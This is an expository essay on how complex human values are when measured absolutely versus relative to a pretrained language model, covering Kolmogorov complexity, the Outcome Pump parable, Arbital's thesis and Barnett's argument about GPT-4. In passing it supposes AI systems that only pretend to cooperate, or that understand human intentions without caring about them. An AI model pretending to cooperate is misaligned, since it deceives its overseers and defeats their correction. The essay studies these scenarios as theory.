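# The complexity of human values relative to a pretrained model

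## What complexity is measured against

The complexity of human values is the amount of information needed to specify what people care about precisely enough for a machine to act on it. An older argument in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is that this amount is very large and that a small error in the specification ruins the result. A newer argument is that a language model has already learned the human concepts from human writing, so a designer has little left to add. The two arguments measure the information from different starting points, and making the starting point explicit resolves part of the disagreement.

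The instruction "be kind" is seven characters long, or 56 bits in ordinary text encoding. To a machine with no language, those bits carry no information about kindness. The sender would also have to supply English or some substitute for it, along with an account of persons, of harm, of wanting something, and of why a lie to a dying man may be kinder than the truth. Nobody has written such a program, and nobody knows how long it would be. But if the machine contains a model of most of the public internet, the 56 bits can select something already present in that model, and the sender may need only a few more bits to specify which sense of "kind" applies.

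Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Occam's Razor* (2007) explains the gap. A sentence is short because its words are labels for concepts that speaker and listener share, and the listener "has already stored the complexity in them". For example, explaining thunder to people as the work of an angry god with a hammer takes far fewer words than explaining Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, but a program that simulates the equations is much easier to write than one that simulates an angry mind. Abbreviating a long sentence to "Fnord" doesn't shorten the full message, because the speaker must first tell the listener what "Fnord" stands for.

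### Predicting text and pursuing goals

A language model is a large neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In pretraining, engineers adjust the weights until the network is good at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of documents. The resulting pretrained model will continue a sermon or a ransom note equally well. Post-training is all the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, usually to make it an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights further on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts them to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

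A system's beliefs are the information about the world that its predictions draw on, and its goals are whatever its actions are organized to bring about. A system can understand what people value without pursuing it, just as a con artist may understand very well what a widow hopes for and use that knowledge to empty her account. A pretrained model that reliably predicts which acts people will call cruel has, in this sense, accurate beliefs about cruelty, but we can't infer from this what a system built from it will pursue. Learning the concept takes some information, and making that concept, and no other, the goal takes a further amount. According to the newer argument, this further amount is small.

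### Absolute and relative complexity

The unit of measurement comes from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently between 1964 and 1966. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, sets out the definitions. Fix a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program. Let V stand for human values in the form of a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is. (That one such function exists, for billions of people who disagree, is an idealization.) The absolute complexity of V, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U produce V from nothing:

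K(V) = min { |p| : U(p) = V }

Now let M be the weights of a pretrained model, as one long string of bits. The relative complexity of V, which textbooks call conditional complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces V when the machine also has M to hand:

K(V | M) = min { |p| : U(p, M) = V }

Only the program p counts towards the length. Bédard describes a machine with a second tape that holds the auxiliary information, which the program can read. Supplying M can never make the shortest program for V noticeably longer, because a program can always ignore the second tape.

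A pretrained model M cannot give every goal a short description. There are only 2^k − 1 programs shorter than k bits, and each produces at most one output when given M as auxiliary input. So fewer than 2^k goals can have descriptions shorter than k bits, however large and well trained M is. Almost all long strings have no description much shorter than themselves, whatever fixed auxiliary information is supplied. A model therefore allows shorter descriptions for some goals than for others, and whether human values are among those goals, and which other goals are, is an empirical question.

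K(V | M) is the length of the shortest program that produces V itself given the model M, and the model's own concept of kindness or goodness may differ from V. This difference tends to get lost in informal discussion. A pointer, meaning a short specification that picks out a concept the model already represents, gives only the model's version of that concept. If that version differs from V in some cases, the program for V must add corrections for those cases, which could be much longer than the pointer. The definition also requires the program to produce V exactly. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement by measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a stated score.

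### Changing the machine

Both definitions mention a machine U, and nothing so far dictates which one. The standard answer is the invariance theorem. For any two machines U₁ and U₂ suited to the purpose, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

where K₁ and K₂ are the complexities that the two machines assign. The constant depends on the two machines and not on x. The proof is short. Since U₁ is universal, someone can write an interpreter that makes it imitate U₂. Put that interpreter in front of any program for U₂, and the combination runs on U₁ and gives the same output. The complexity on U₁ therefore exceeds the complexity on U₂ by at most the length of the interpreter, and the same argument works in the other direction. Bédard's illustration is a pair of programming languages: the shortest Python program and the shortest LISP program for a string can differ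 in length, but never by more than a fixed amount.

Kolmogorov expected the choice of machine to make only a modest difference to complexity. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, quote his 1965 paper, where he supposed that estimates from reasonable machines would differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". If so, the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would be nearly the same on any reasonable machine.

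The constant c is no longer a technicality when the machine contains a language model. A model with 7 billion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number, occupies 7 × 10^9 × 16 = 1.12 × 10^11 bits, or 14 gigabytes. A universal machine with these weights permanently loaded is still universal, so the theorem still holds. But an interpreter that lets a bare machine imitate this one has to include the weights, so c can be slightly more than 1.12 × 10^11 bits. That is enough to store more than four thousand copies of *War and Peace*, which takes up about 3 megabytes as plain English text.

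The constant also depends on the direction of translation. Adapting a program for the bare machine to run on the loaded machine adds only a few bits, while translating in the other direction adds gigabytes. Bédard says the constant "may be large, but for strings large enough, it is irrelevant". That is true, but it doesn't help here because nobody has shown that V is large enough. If, purely for illustration, human values took ten billion bits to write down on a bare machine, the theorem would allow them to take a few hundred bits on the machine with the model inside. Human values can therefore be complex as measured by K(V) and simple as measured by K(V | M).

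The 14 gigabytes are an upper limit, and the weights probably contain a good deal less information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran an ordinary zip compressor on Olmo3 7B, an open model of about this size, and the file shrank by 20.5%, which would reduce 14 gigabytes to about 11. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on data that included uniformly random strings, which have no pattern to learn and can only be memorized. They found that memorization levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, 7 billion parameters would hold 2.5 × 10^10 bits, or roughly 3 gigabytes. This figure is only a rough guide, because their largest models had 1.5 billion parameters and a capacity for storing random data is not the same as the shortest description of a set of weights. It still exceeds Kolmogorov's hundreds of bits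 by a factor of tens of millions or more.

### Where the bits went

The two complexities stand in a simple relation:

K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V | M) + a small constant

Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove a version of this for tasks by constructing a program. For V, the program contains the shortest description of M, the shortest program that produces V given M, and a few instructions to run the two in sequence. It produces V with no other input, so K(V) cannot be greater than its length.

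Suppose that 1,000 bits are enough to pick out V given the model. The bound then allows K(V) to be as large as the model plus 1,000 bits. If K(V) is ten billion bits, as in the illustration above, all but 1,000 of them must already be in M. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information a model contains about a task as this difference, absolute complexity minus relative complexity. Pretraining extracted those bits from what people wrote and stored them in the weights. As in the "Fnord" example, the message is short because the listener already has the codebook. Pretraining is expensive, but whether that matters depends on the purpose. A designer who already has a pretrained model doesn't have to pay for it again, so K(V | M) is the relevant number for that designer.

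The bound is only an upper limit, though. A small K(V | M) is equally compatible with values that were simple all along, and the mathematics offers little help in ruling that out. No program can compute K for arbitrary strings. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with complexity above a billion bits. That short program would then be a description of the string far below a billion bits, which is a contradiction. Anyone can establish an upper bound on a string's complexity by exhibiting a program that prints it, but lower bounds are much harder to get. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) cite a theorem of Chaitin's: any given formal system has a length L such that it cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds L. On typical machines, L is often no more than a few thousand bits. So nobody will prove that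 human values have an absolute complexity of a million bits, even if they do. Any figure for K(V), including Yudkowsky's estimate in bits, has to rest on argument about what values contain.

Another difficulty is that K counts a program's length but not its running time. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in board games by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. Its weights fill a large file, but the rules of the game and the training procedure are short, and together they regenerate the weights. The network's K is therefore small, even though AlphaZero seems to have learned a great deal. For a language model, this approach shortens the description less, because the program must include the training text, or some way of generating it, and that text runs to terabytes.

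Finzi and colleagues propose to count only programs that finish within a fixed time. Their clearest example is a cryptographic generator, which stretches a short secret seed into a long string that looks random. The generator and seed together are a short description of the string, but an observer with realistic computing power and no seed can find no pattern in it. Similarly, a very short program might define human values V given M, but only through a computation that no one could ever run. K(V | M) would then be tiny, but that would not help a designer, who needs a pointer that is short and also takes little computation to run.

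### Shorter goals get more weight

Complexity matters to alignment partly because of a rule for assigning probabilities, the simplicity prior, which goes back to Solomonoff:

weight of a goal ≈ 2^−K, where K is its complexity in bits

The rule weights a program of length K by 2^−K, which is the probability that random bits fed to a universal machine spell out that program. These probabilities add up to at most 1 only if every program marks its own end, so technical work builds that requirement into K. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a goal that takes 20 bits more than another starts out about a million times less likely.

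A goal's weight depends heavily on which K goes into the exponent. On a bare machine the exponent is K(V), and if that is in the billions, a random draw has almost no chance of producing human values. For a process that starts from a pretrained model, the natural exponent is K(V | M), which might be a few hundred or a few thousand. The invariance theorem does little to limit this difference, because a constant of c bits in the complexity becomes a factor of up to 2^c in the weight. The two priors can also rank two goals in opposite orders.

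Either way, the formula idealizes what training favours. A training run starts from one set of weights and moves them in small steps that reduce the error on its examples, rather than drawing programs at random and keeping the ones that fit. Where it ends up depends on the architecture, on the data and their order, and on which solutions those small steps can reach. Behaviours with short descriptions may well tend to be easier to learn, but there is at least one well-documented case where description length does not predict ease of learning. Reversing a text changes its Kolmogorov complexity by a few bits at most, the length of an instruction to read it backwards. Yet language models learn English better in its normal order than in reverse, a result that Finzi and colleagues count among the facts that classical information theory fails to explain. A goal with a short description given M is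 a plausible candidate for what post-training will produce, but only experiments on real training runs can settle how plausible it is.

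## The argument that human values are complex

The older argument dates from years before any language model could hold a conversation. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) presents it as a parable about the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device containing a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If you set it to reset time until its sensors register heads, and then flip a coin, you will see heads. The device has no mind and takes no instructions in English, so its user has to describe the outcome in terms that its scanners and pattern-matching software can handle.

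### Repairing a wish

The user can also grade outcomes, by giving each one its own probability of a reset. Yudkowsky calls this grading the future function. If r(x) is the reset probability for an outcome x, and P(x) is how likely x was to begin with, then the chance of ending up with x is proportional to

P(x) × (1 − r(x))

In his example, a fair coin comes up tails at odds of 99 to 1 when the reset probability is 99% on heads and 1% on tails. The pump makes some events that might have happened anyway far more likely, without doing any planning.

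In the story, the user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and the user's elderly mother is inside. The user holds up her photograph, and the software matches her head and shoulders, then selects the rest of her body because it is attached. The future function favours outcomes in which that body is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her far from the centre, which satisfies the function but kills her.

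Suppose there was one chance in ten that a fire crew would carry her 20 metres, and one in ten thousand that an exploding gas main would throw her 100 metres. The explosion is the more likely result if the function weights 100 metres more than a thousand times as heavily as 20 metres. If the weighting had favoured distance only mildly, the fire crew would probably have come.

The pump has a safeguard, an Emergency Regret Button, meant to cover whatever the user forgot to mention. Every future function automatically gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses it. The safeguard fails when a burning beam kills the user before anyone can press the button, because a future in which nobody presses it passes this test.

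In a kinder version, the user tries again and rules out futures in which the building's materials scatter over a large volume. The mother then falls from an upper window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky next drafts a longer wish in the manner of the Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to word wishes so that no genie could twist them. The draft forbids exploding the building, crumbling the walls so that there is no building left to be inside, and waiting until the fire has burned out and a rescue worker can remove the body. Each clause rules out one bad outcome but leaves all the others possible. He compares the exercise to teaching a machine arithmetic by typing in one sum after another, which never ends because the machine lacks the rule that generates the answers.

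The missing rule has to cover a great deal. The user wants the mother alive and unburned. A rescue by a giant purple monster would be worse than a rescue by a fireman, because it would terrify her, but much better than letting her burn. A wormhole that drops her on a desert island would save her life but separate her from everyone she knows. The rule must also cover what may be sacrificed to save her. Sacrificing the family dog would be acceptable, though it would be better to avoid it. Harder cases include sacrificing a convicted murderer, or every surviving copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G minor. The rule must also determine whether she counts as saved if only her head survives and a cryonics team is waiting outside to freeze it. Yudkowsky grants that some finite message would capture all the judgments a person would make, but he claims that the message is long and that "There is no safe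 wish smaller than an entire human morality."

People underestimate how long a full description of human values would be because they never consider the plans they would find abhorrent. Someone shouting for help to get a person out of a building doesn't think to forbid blowing it up, because a human rescuer wouldn't consider that. Yudkowsky draws a parallel with biology. Some early theorists considered only solutions they would have used themselves, and so expected that selection for small populations would lead animals to restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

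In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the parable, protesting that people were citing it as a prediction that superintelligent machines would fail to understand human wishes. He writes that the parable is about the complexity of what one has to get such a machine to want. The choice of device supports him, since the Outcome Pump makes no predictions that could be wrong. But the device also sets the starting point from which complexity is measured. The pump has no concept of a mother, so the user has to define "my mother" with a photograph and a rule about attached body parts. The pump is therefore close to the bare machine of algorithmic information theory, and the length of a safe wish is close to K(V).

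One short wish in the parable does work. If a genie shares all your criteria for judging outcomes, you can safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for." The wish can be short because it points to criteria the genie already has. Yudkowsky requires the genie to *share* the criteria, and merely knowing them is not enough.

### From parable to thesis

Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, made the same case to an academic conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He observes that people new to the problem of making a superintelligent system turn out well tend to propose a simple design that supposedly suffices, or else to say that constraining the machine is unnecessary. He thinks the problem can be solved, though not simply, and recommends that the machine learn human values in detail and inherit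 them. The thesis is the title of the longer version, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. The 2011 recommendation concedes that the designer need not specify those values by hand. If a machine learns values from people, then people supply most of the information and the designer writes only the learning procedure. Yudkowsky is arguing against short designs that lack such a source of information.

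Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, limits its thesis to solutions that are not "meta". Its author explains in the comments that a meta solution adds a level of indirection, as when an AI learns values from labelled examples or models what its user means. According to the thesis, if an AI must be complete when its makers finish it and cannot observe humans afterwards, its preferences would have to contain a large amount of information before it did acceptably right things.

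The main evidence is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, and adventure. Perhaps some of these are only means to others. For example, freedom tends to make people happier. Arbital responds by considering an AI devoted to happiness. A weak one might grant people a little freedom because that is a means within its reach, but a powerful one would find something better for its purpose, such as a vast number of brains fixed at maximum happiness. This outcome leaves out freedom, so what people value in freedom is more than its effect on happiness. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* similarly argues that survival explains countless human actions but leaves much of human life unexplained.

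Factual reasoning has a small core, roughly a preference for simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. That is why human brains, which natural selection shaped for questions about fruit trees and poisonous snakes, could later work out general relativity. On the Arbital account, values have no such core, so an AI trained to behave well on three kinds of problem may behave badly on a fourth that resembles none of them. This part of the thesis bears most directly on training, because it predicts how far good behaviour will generalize.

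Arbital breaks the thesis into parts, one of which is intrinsic complexity, the claim that human values consist of many independent facts. It illustrates this with an imaginary exchange between an AI and its makers about "worthwhile happiness". The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After its makers explain the mistake, it proposes a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, and after more explanation, a person in a simulated paradise. The makers then have to say why friendships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. None of the makers' explanations follows from the earlier ones.

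Incompressibility means that no short principle generates those facts. Arbital argues for this by pointing out that almost all long strings have no much shorter description, but that applies to strings drawn at random, and human values were not drawn at random. English prose compresses well because orderly processes produced it, and evolution and upbringing may have made human values similarly orderly. Failed attempts to reduce value to a single principle are better evidence. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to reduce it to improvements in the compression of sensory information, but neither persuaded many people that his account was complete.

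The remaining part of the argument is fragility of value, the thesis that strongly optimizing an almost right goal does not give an almost good result. *But exactly how complex and fragile*, a skeptic's essay, treats complexity and fragility together as the traditional case that alignment is hard.

The wording of the thesis has also varied. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* calls niceness "hard to specify and easy to get wrong", while Arbital's wording is "requires a lot of work to specify". Training a model on most of the public internet takes a lot of work, and some of that work may help specify niceness, but the company that does it could still get niceness wrong.

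According to Arbital, the thesis also holds only relative to what developers could do in practice. It is true if, *relative to viable and acceptable real-world methods of developing AI*, nobody has a reliably knowable way to give an AI object-level preferences that are algorithmically simple and also achieve enough of the possible value. The qualifier is needed because a Turing machine (an idealized computer) with only a hundred states could perhaps pick out human values by re-running evolution, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembled humanity. K(V) would then be tiny. But nobody could run the program, and running it would be monstrous, since the discarded species would consist of thinking beings. So the thesis concerns the shortest specification that someone could find and use, which is close to the time-limited complexity that Finzi and colleagues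 recommend.

Now that pretraining is a viable method, a short pointer into a pretrained model might seem to specify human values. Most defenders of the thesis would probably say that this doesn't refute it, because the definition excludes any further look at humans, and the model was trained on a large amount of human writing. One could argue that it does, since the pointer itself is algorithmically simple. On the defenders' reading, the thesis survives but is of little use to a designer who already has the model.

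A commenter on the Arbital entry doubted that the exact degree of complexity matters much for policy. Even if everyone were certain that they wanted only diamonds, the commenter argued, nobody should irrevocably commit an AI to one concrete definition of the goal. The reply was that complexity causes trouble in modest tasks too, since someone who asks an AI to paint all the cars pink must still convey that it shouldn't fill the galaxies with pink cars.

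### How many bits

In 2024, in the comments on his parable, Yudkowsky suggested that a few tens of thousands of bits might have to enter a system's preferences. He said the exact figure was hard to estimate, but it was more than a hundred and less than a billion, and anything in that range was approximately the same problem. He added that he was not claiming in the parable that entering the bits is difficult. Using 13,333 bits as an illustration, he left open the possibility that people could type them in as yes-or-no answers.

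He didn't specify the machine that would receive those bits. As an absolute complexity, 13,333 bits is hard to believe. That is 1,667 bytes, about one double-spaced page of text, and on a bare machine that page would have to define persons, injuries and friendships well enough for a program to recognize them. According to Arbital, even a rule for telling which pictures contain cats is impossible to write by hand.

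The figure is much more plausible for a system that already has a model of the world. A yes-or-no answer conveys one bit only if the machine can already represent the question, and representing whether your mother should be alive when she leaves the building takes a lot of knowledge about mothers and death. Yudkowsky also allows the system any beliefs and counts only the information in its preferences. His illustration is therefore most naturally read as a relative complexity, though relative to the knowledge of a superintelligence and not of any existing model. The top of his range, a billion bits (125 megabytes), is large enough that it could also be an absolute figure.

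If that reading is right, the older and newer arguments may differ little on the size of the addition. A few kilobytes would be a small addition to a model that occupies gigabytes. The arguments would still differ on how to get those kilobytes into the preferences, and on whether some other goal needs fewer.

Whether 100 bits and a billion bits pose "approximately the same problem" depends on how a system acquires them. If it acquires its goal by chance, the odds against getting the right one are already about 10^30 to 1 at 100 bits, so it hardly matters that they are about 10^4,013 to 1 at 13,333 bits. If people supply the bits by answering questions, the number of bits matters a great deal. At ten seconds an answer, 100 answers take less than twenty minutes, 13,333 take about 37 hours, and a billion would take one person more than three centuries, working nonstop.

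### Chance and pointing

The same 2024 discussion distinguished two arguments that had long shared the name "complexity". One of them may be called the argument from chance.

1. When people try to write down by hand what they want, they fail.
2. So what they want is algorithmically complex.
3. An AI will get its values through some process, and that process makes some values more probable than others.
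4. Its designers want to shift those probabilities towards their own values.
5. Nobody understands how to shift them towards anything specific.
6. Left to itself, the process probably penalizes absolute complexity heavily, so that complex values are less likely to emerge than simple ones.

It follows that an AI is unlikely to share human values unless someone intervenes skilfully. Nobody knows how to do that, so an AI is unlikely to share them. In an early version of this argument, the LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* states that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so a random AGI is highly unlikely to maximize them.

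The argument from pointing starts from the same premises, that handwritten specifications of human values fail, that human values are therefore complex, and that designers want to influence what the AI ends up valuing. Two more premises are that more complex values are harder to point at, and that values take more work to instil when they are harder to point at. The conclusion is that giving an AI human values would take a lot of work.

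Both arguments infer that human values are complex from people's long failure to write them down. That failure is some evidence that no short description exists, but people could also have failed because a short description exists and is hard to find. Astronomers, for example, took centuries to find a law of planetary motion that fits on one line.

A pointer to a complex concept can be short if a pretrained model already represents that concept. Matthew Barnett, the best-known critic of the older argument that complex values are hard to point at, holds that a usable function for rating outcomes gives designers something simple to point an AI at. If so, complexity is no longer much of an obstacle to pointing an AI at human values, at least where the model's concept of them is accurate enough.

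The effect on the argument from chance depends on whether the process penalizes K(V), as the sixth premise assumes, or K(V | M), in which case the penalty on human values may be very small. In the 2024 discussion, the argument's defender rejected the switch to relative complexity with an analogy. A scientist wants stem cells that will grow into meat in a vat. The cells need about 500 particular gene variants, and she has no precise way to introduce them. A colleague then publishes a formula that scores how well any genome would serve this purpose. The target can now be described briefly as the genome that scores highest, but her cells are no more likely to acquire the 500 variants, because the formula gives her no new way to change the cells.

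The analogy is fair for knowledge that sits outside the thing one is trying to change, as when the formula is in a computer and the cells are in a dish. Post-training, however, adjusts the same weights in which the model stores its concepts, so it can build on a concept of kindness in a way that a cell cannot build on a published formula. Another participant similarly objected that the analogy fits only if nobody has any idea how to use a system's knowledge to direct its behaviour, and said that several plausible ideas now exist.

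One reply to Yudkowsky is based on observed behaviour. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, usually does what its user asks rather than merely understanding the request, though such a model may still write a rhyming poem when asked for one that doesn't rhyme. The model's usual compliance is evidence against the premise that nobody can shift an AI's behaviour towards anything specific. It is weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would pursue with little supervision, which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind.

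The argument from chance also faces an objection that doesn't depend on language models. The complexity of human values adds very little to its conclusion. Suppose the argument's fifth premise is right and nobody can steer the process at all. If human values take N bits to specify, there are 2^N strings of that length, and only one is the string the designers hoped for. The odds against hitting it are about 2^N to 1, which is long even when N is modest. N must be more than a handful of bits, since even a crude handwritten goal that mentions "humans" needs some account of what a human is. So a process that nobody can steer would miss almost any particular goal that people chose in advance, whether simple or complex.

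The objection applies equally to anyone who is reassured that human values take less information to specify given a pretrained model. Even if the model shortened the description from a billion bits to a few hundred, an unguided process would still have no realistic chance of arriving at those values.

Complexity matters when designers have partial control over an AI's goal. Suppose they can reliably fix 200 bits of the goal and chance sets the rest. They can obtain any goal that takes 200 bits or fewer, but if the goal takes 13,333 bits, chance sets the other 13,133 and they fail. So it matters a great deal whether human values take a hundred bits to specify or ten thousand, and a pretrained model that shortens the description could bring them within reach. Control may also be uneven. For example, designers might find it easy to influence how ambitious a system is but hard to influence what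 it is ambitious about. Actual training probably gives designers partial control, so they need to know both how many bits their intended goal takes and how much control training provides.

Values may not be the most complex thing that designers ask for. One commenter imagined a training process that works well until the required behaviour passes some threshold of complexity, and beyond that tends to produce systems that only pretend to cooperate. In that case, the danger comes from the most complex demand. That could easily be inventing molecular machinery, and ordinary moral constraints could be considerably simpler.

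### Are human values really complex?

One defender of the thesis argued that complexity should be the default assumption, because people make decisions with their brains, brains are intricate, and simplicity is rare enough to need strong evidence. The objection is that people might discard much of this intricacy if they reflected on what they wanted. For example, a full description of a man's brain would include his dislike of a particular wallpaper, but he may not care whether the future respects that dislike. Only what people would keep after reflection counts towards V, and nobody has measured how much that is.

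If human values descend from drives that natural selection wrote into our genes, an account Yudkowsky himself has defended, then the size of the human genome gives one upper limit on their complexity. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. That is about one-eighteenth of the nominal size of a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters. The genome also encodes the rest of the body, so the share that shapes motivation must be much smaller. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might produce motivation, talks of thousands of lines of pseudocode in what he calls the brain's steering system. At 40 characters a line, 5,000 lines would come to 1.6 million bits.

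The invariance theorem makes clear that these figures depend on the machine that runs the program. A genome runs on a living cell in a womb, and a bare computer would need an interpreter for it. That interpreter might be short if it only had to encode the laws of chemistry, but nobody could run a simulation of a growing brain at that level of detail. The genome is therefore no more useful as a practical specification of human values than the Turing machine that re-runs evolution.

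Another argument for simplicity holds that values pass through a bottleneck. The innate parts of the brain can influence the rest only through a limited number of channels, so human motivation may vary along only a few independent dimensions. If so, an observer could work out what people want from far less evidence. The argument borrows a result from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's 2004 work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers goals by watching an expert act. If the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features, then it suffices to watch

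m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. Here ε is the loss of performance one will tolerate, γ says how much the future counts, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Set ε to 0.1, γ to 0.99 and δ to 0.05. With the usual bracketing, in which only ε(1 − γ) is squared, a thousand features then call for about 21 billion demonstrations and ten features for about 120 million.

The formula gives a number of demonstrations that is always enough, but a learner may need fewer. The proponent of the bottleneck argument took a total of that size as a sign that complex values would be hopeless to learn, but claimed confidence only in the direction of the effect.

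A more basic problem is that the formula assumes the features are already known. Ten numbers may be enough to specify how much weight a person gives to each of ten features, but if one of those features is "friendship", somebody still has to supply the concept. A critic of the bottleneck argument gave the example of a language model that may represent how elephant-like something is by a single number. An alien who had never heard of elephants would learn nothing from that number. A low count of dimensions therefore suggests a short description relative to a mind that already has the features, but it gives little information about K(V).

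Learning and culture weaken both arguments for simplicity. A short innate reward function can train a brain that takes much longer to describe, because the brain also absorbs information from its surroundings. The same critic pointed out that a simple training objective likewise doesn't limit the complexity of a trained AI's values, since the training data also contribute. For example, Yudkowsky's user might care about the survival of Bach's Little Fugue in G minor, which the genome doesn't encode. Any upper limit on the complexity of adult values must therefore count the information people absorb from experience and culture as well as the genome.

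But people also pass on culture largely in words, which language models learn from. A fugue that adds to the absolute complexity of human values may add almost nothing to their complexity relative to a model trained on two centuries of writing about Bach.

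## The argument that a pretrained model makes values cheap to specify

GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, gave sensible answers to most ethical questions and usually did what its users meant, even when they worded their requests loosely. Later that year, Matthew Barnett argued that this was good news about specifying human values. He addressed the argument to Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the older argument was developed. Barnett's argument has four premises.

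1. People can ask a model like GPT-4 which outcomes are good and which are bad, and it answers openly and almost as reliably as an ordinary person.
2. A function that people can run to rate outcomes, with about that reliability, is an adequate solution to value identification.
3. A program can refer to such a function in a few lines, however much information the function contains.
4. So an AI that is to pursue human values needs only a goal with a short description, namely to maximize whatever that function returns.

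It follows that the complexity of human values no longer makes them hard to specify. The argument does not establish whether anyone can get an AI to adopt the specified goal.

Barnett stresses the word "openly". An AI that understands what people value might lie about it or stay silent, and then nobody could use its understanding to rate outcomes. GPT-4 answers when asked, so a program can send it a description of an outcome, ask how good the outcome is on a scale from 0 to 100, and return the number. A 200-character question takes 1,600 bits, and the rest of the program is a few lines of code.

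One sympathetic reader said that someone in 2000 who learned that a 100-line Python program could specify human values perfectly should conclude that those values aren't very complex. By 2023, the reader said, such a program existed, except that it drew its answers from GPT-4's weights and they were only as good as a fairly thoughtful person's. Because the program depends on those weights, its hundred lines give an upper bound on K(V | M), not on K(V). Barnett accepted most of this summary but said his main point was that developers now have an explicit representation of human values that is cheap to run and can be used in training, not that those values are simple.

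In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, developers write a principle in English, such as "Be nice". A language model then classifies possible training examples by whether they fit the principle, and only those it classifies as fitting go into the training data. The developers write just seven characters and never define niceness, because the classification relies on the model's own concept of it.

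The premise about adequacy is the easiest to dispute, since a judge as good as an ordinary person may not be good enough for a superintelligence to obey. Barnett replied that the older argument never set a higher standard. In Yudkowsky's parable of the Outcome Pump, the message must capture the judgments that its user, an ordinary person, would make. This reading of the parable is fair, but it doesn't settle how accurate the function must be once something optimizes it strongly, which is a question about fragility more than complexity.

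### What Barnett did not claim

Barnett's historical claim is that MIRI considered it hard both to write an explicit function that matches ordinary human judgment and to get an AI to maximize it. He takes GPT-4 as evidence that the function is easier to obtain than MIRI thought. Many readers took him to be saying that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand people. He denied this several times in the original essay, and again in May 2024, when Yudkowsky attached a note to the wish parable. Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about maximizing them, that value identification is completely solved, or that alignment is easy.

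His best evidence is a 2017 talk by Soares. Soares retold the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it a fairly realistic depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He also said that the critical work lay in designing a process to learn the right objective and in connecting the AI's search for good actions to that objective, which do seem to be two tasks.

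A defender of the cauldron example replied that it is about the difficulty of finding any ranking of outcomes such that *maximizing* it fills the cauldron and does no serious harm, not about a machine failing to understand the word "fill". No obvious patch makes finding such a ranking easy. Another participant pointed out that developers now train AI systems to do modest tasks all the time without writing down such a ranking, and guessed MIRI would answer that this stops working once systems make plans too complicated for people to supervise. If that is MIRI's view, the two sides agree about present systems more than the argument suggests.

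### Knowing and caring

MIRI usually replies that "the genie knows but doesn't care", and Bensinger set out the reasoning behind this slogan well before GPT-4. A superintelligence would know what you meant by "fulfil my values", probably better than you do, but knowing your values wouldn't make them its goal. Bensinger assumed that a superintelligence would grow from a "seed", a simpler program that improves itself, and that people would have to write the seed's goal before anything existed that could understand the words "be friendly". By the time the system understood them, it would already have some other goal and no reason to change it.

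Barnett noticed that the genie in this argument faithfully pursues the goal its makers wrote but doesn't care what they intended. So the slogan is partly about bad specifications, and a better specification would help. The argument also depends on AI becoming too powerful to control before it understands what people mean. Language models gained this understanding while they were still weak enough for people to control, and Yudkowsky has said that he and his colleagues didn't expect GPT-4. People can therefore consult a machine that understands "be friendly" before they build a dangerous one. This removes the part of the argument that rests on the seed's ignorance, but it doesn't show that a system trained with such help will care about what its makers intended.

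Yudkowsky himself replies that complexity matters because every bit of it has to get into the AI's preferences, and putting it into the AI's predictions doesn't do that. He compares progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would use bearings, but better bearings are no reason to expect that anyone can build one. In 2024 he granted that a perfect black box for evaluating outcomes might simplify some approaches to alignment. He thinks those approaches would still fail because nobody can direct an AI's preferences at a chosen target.

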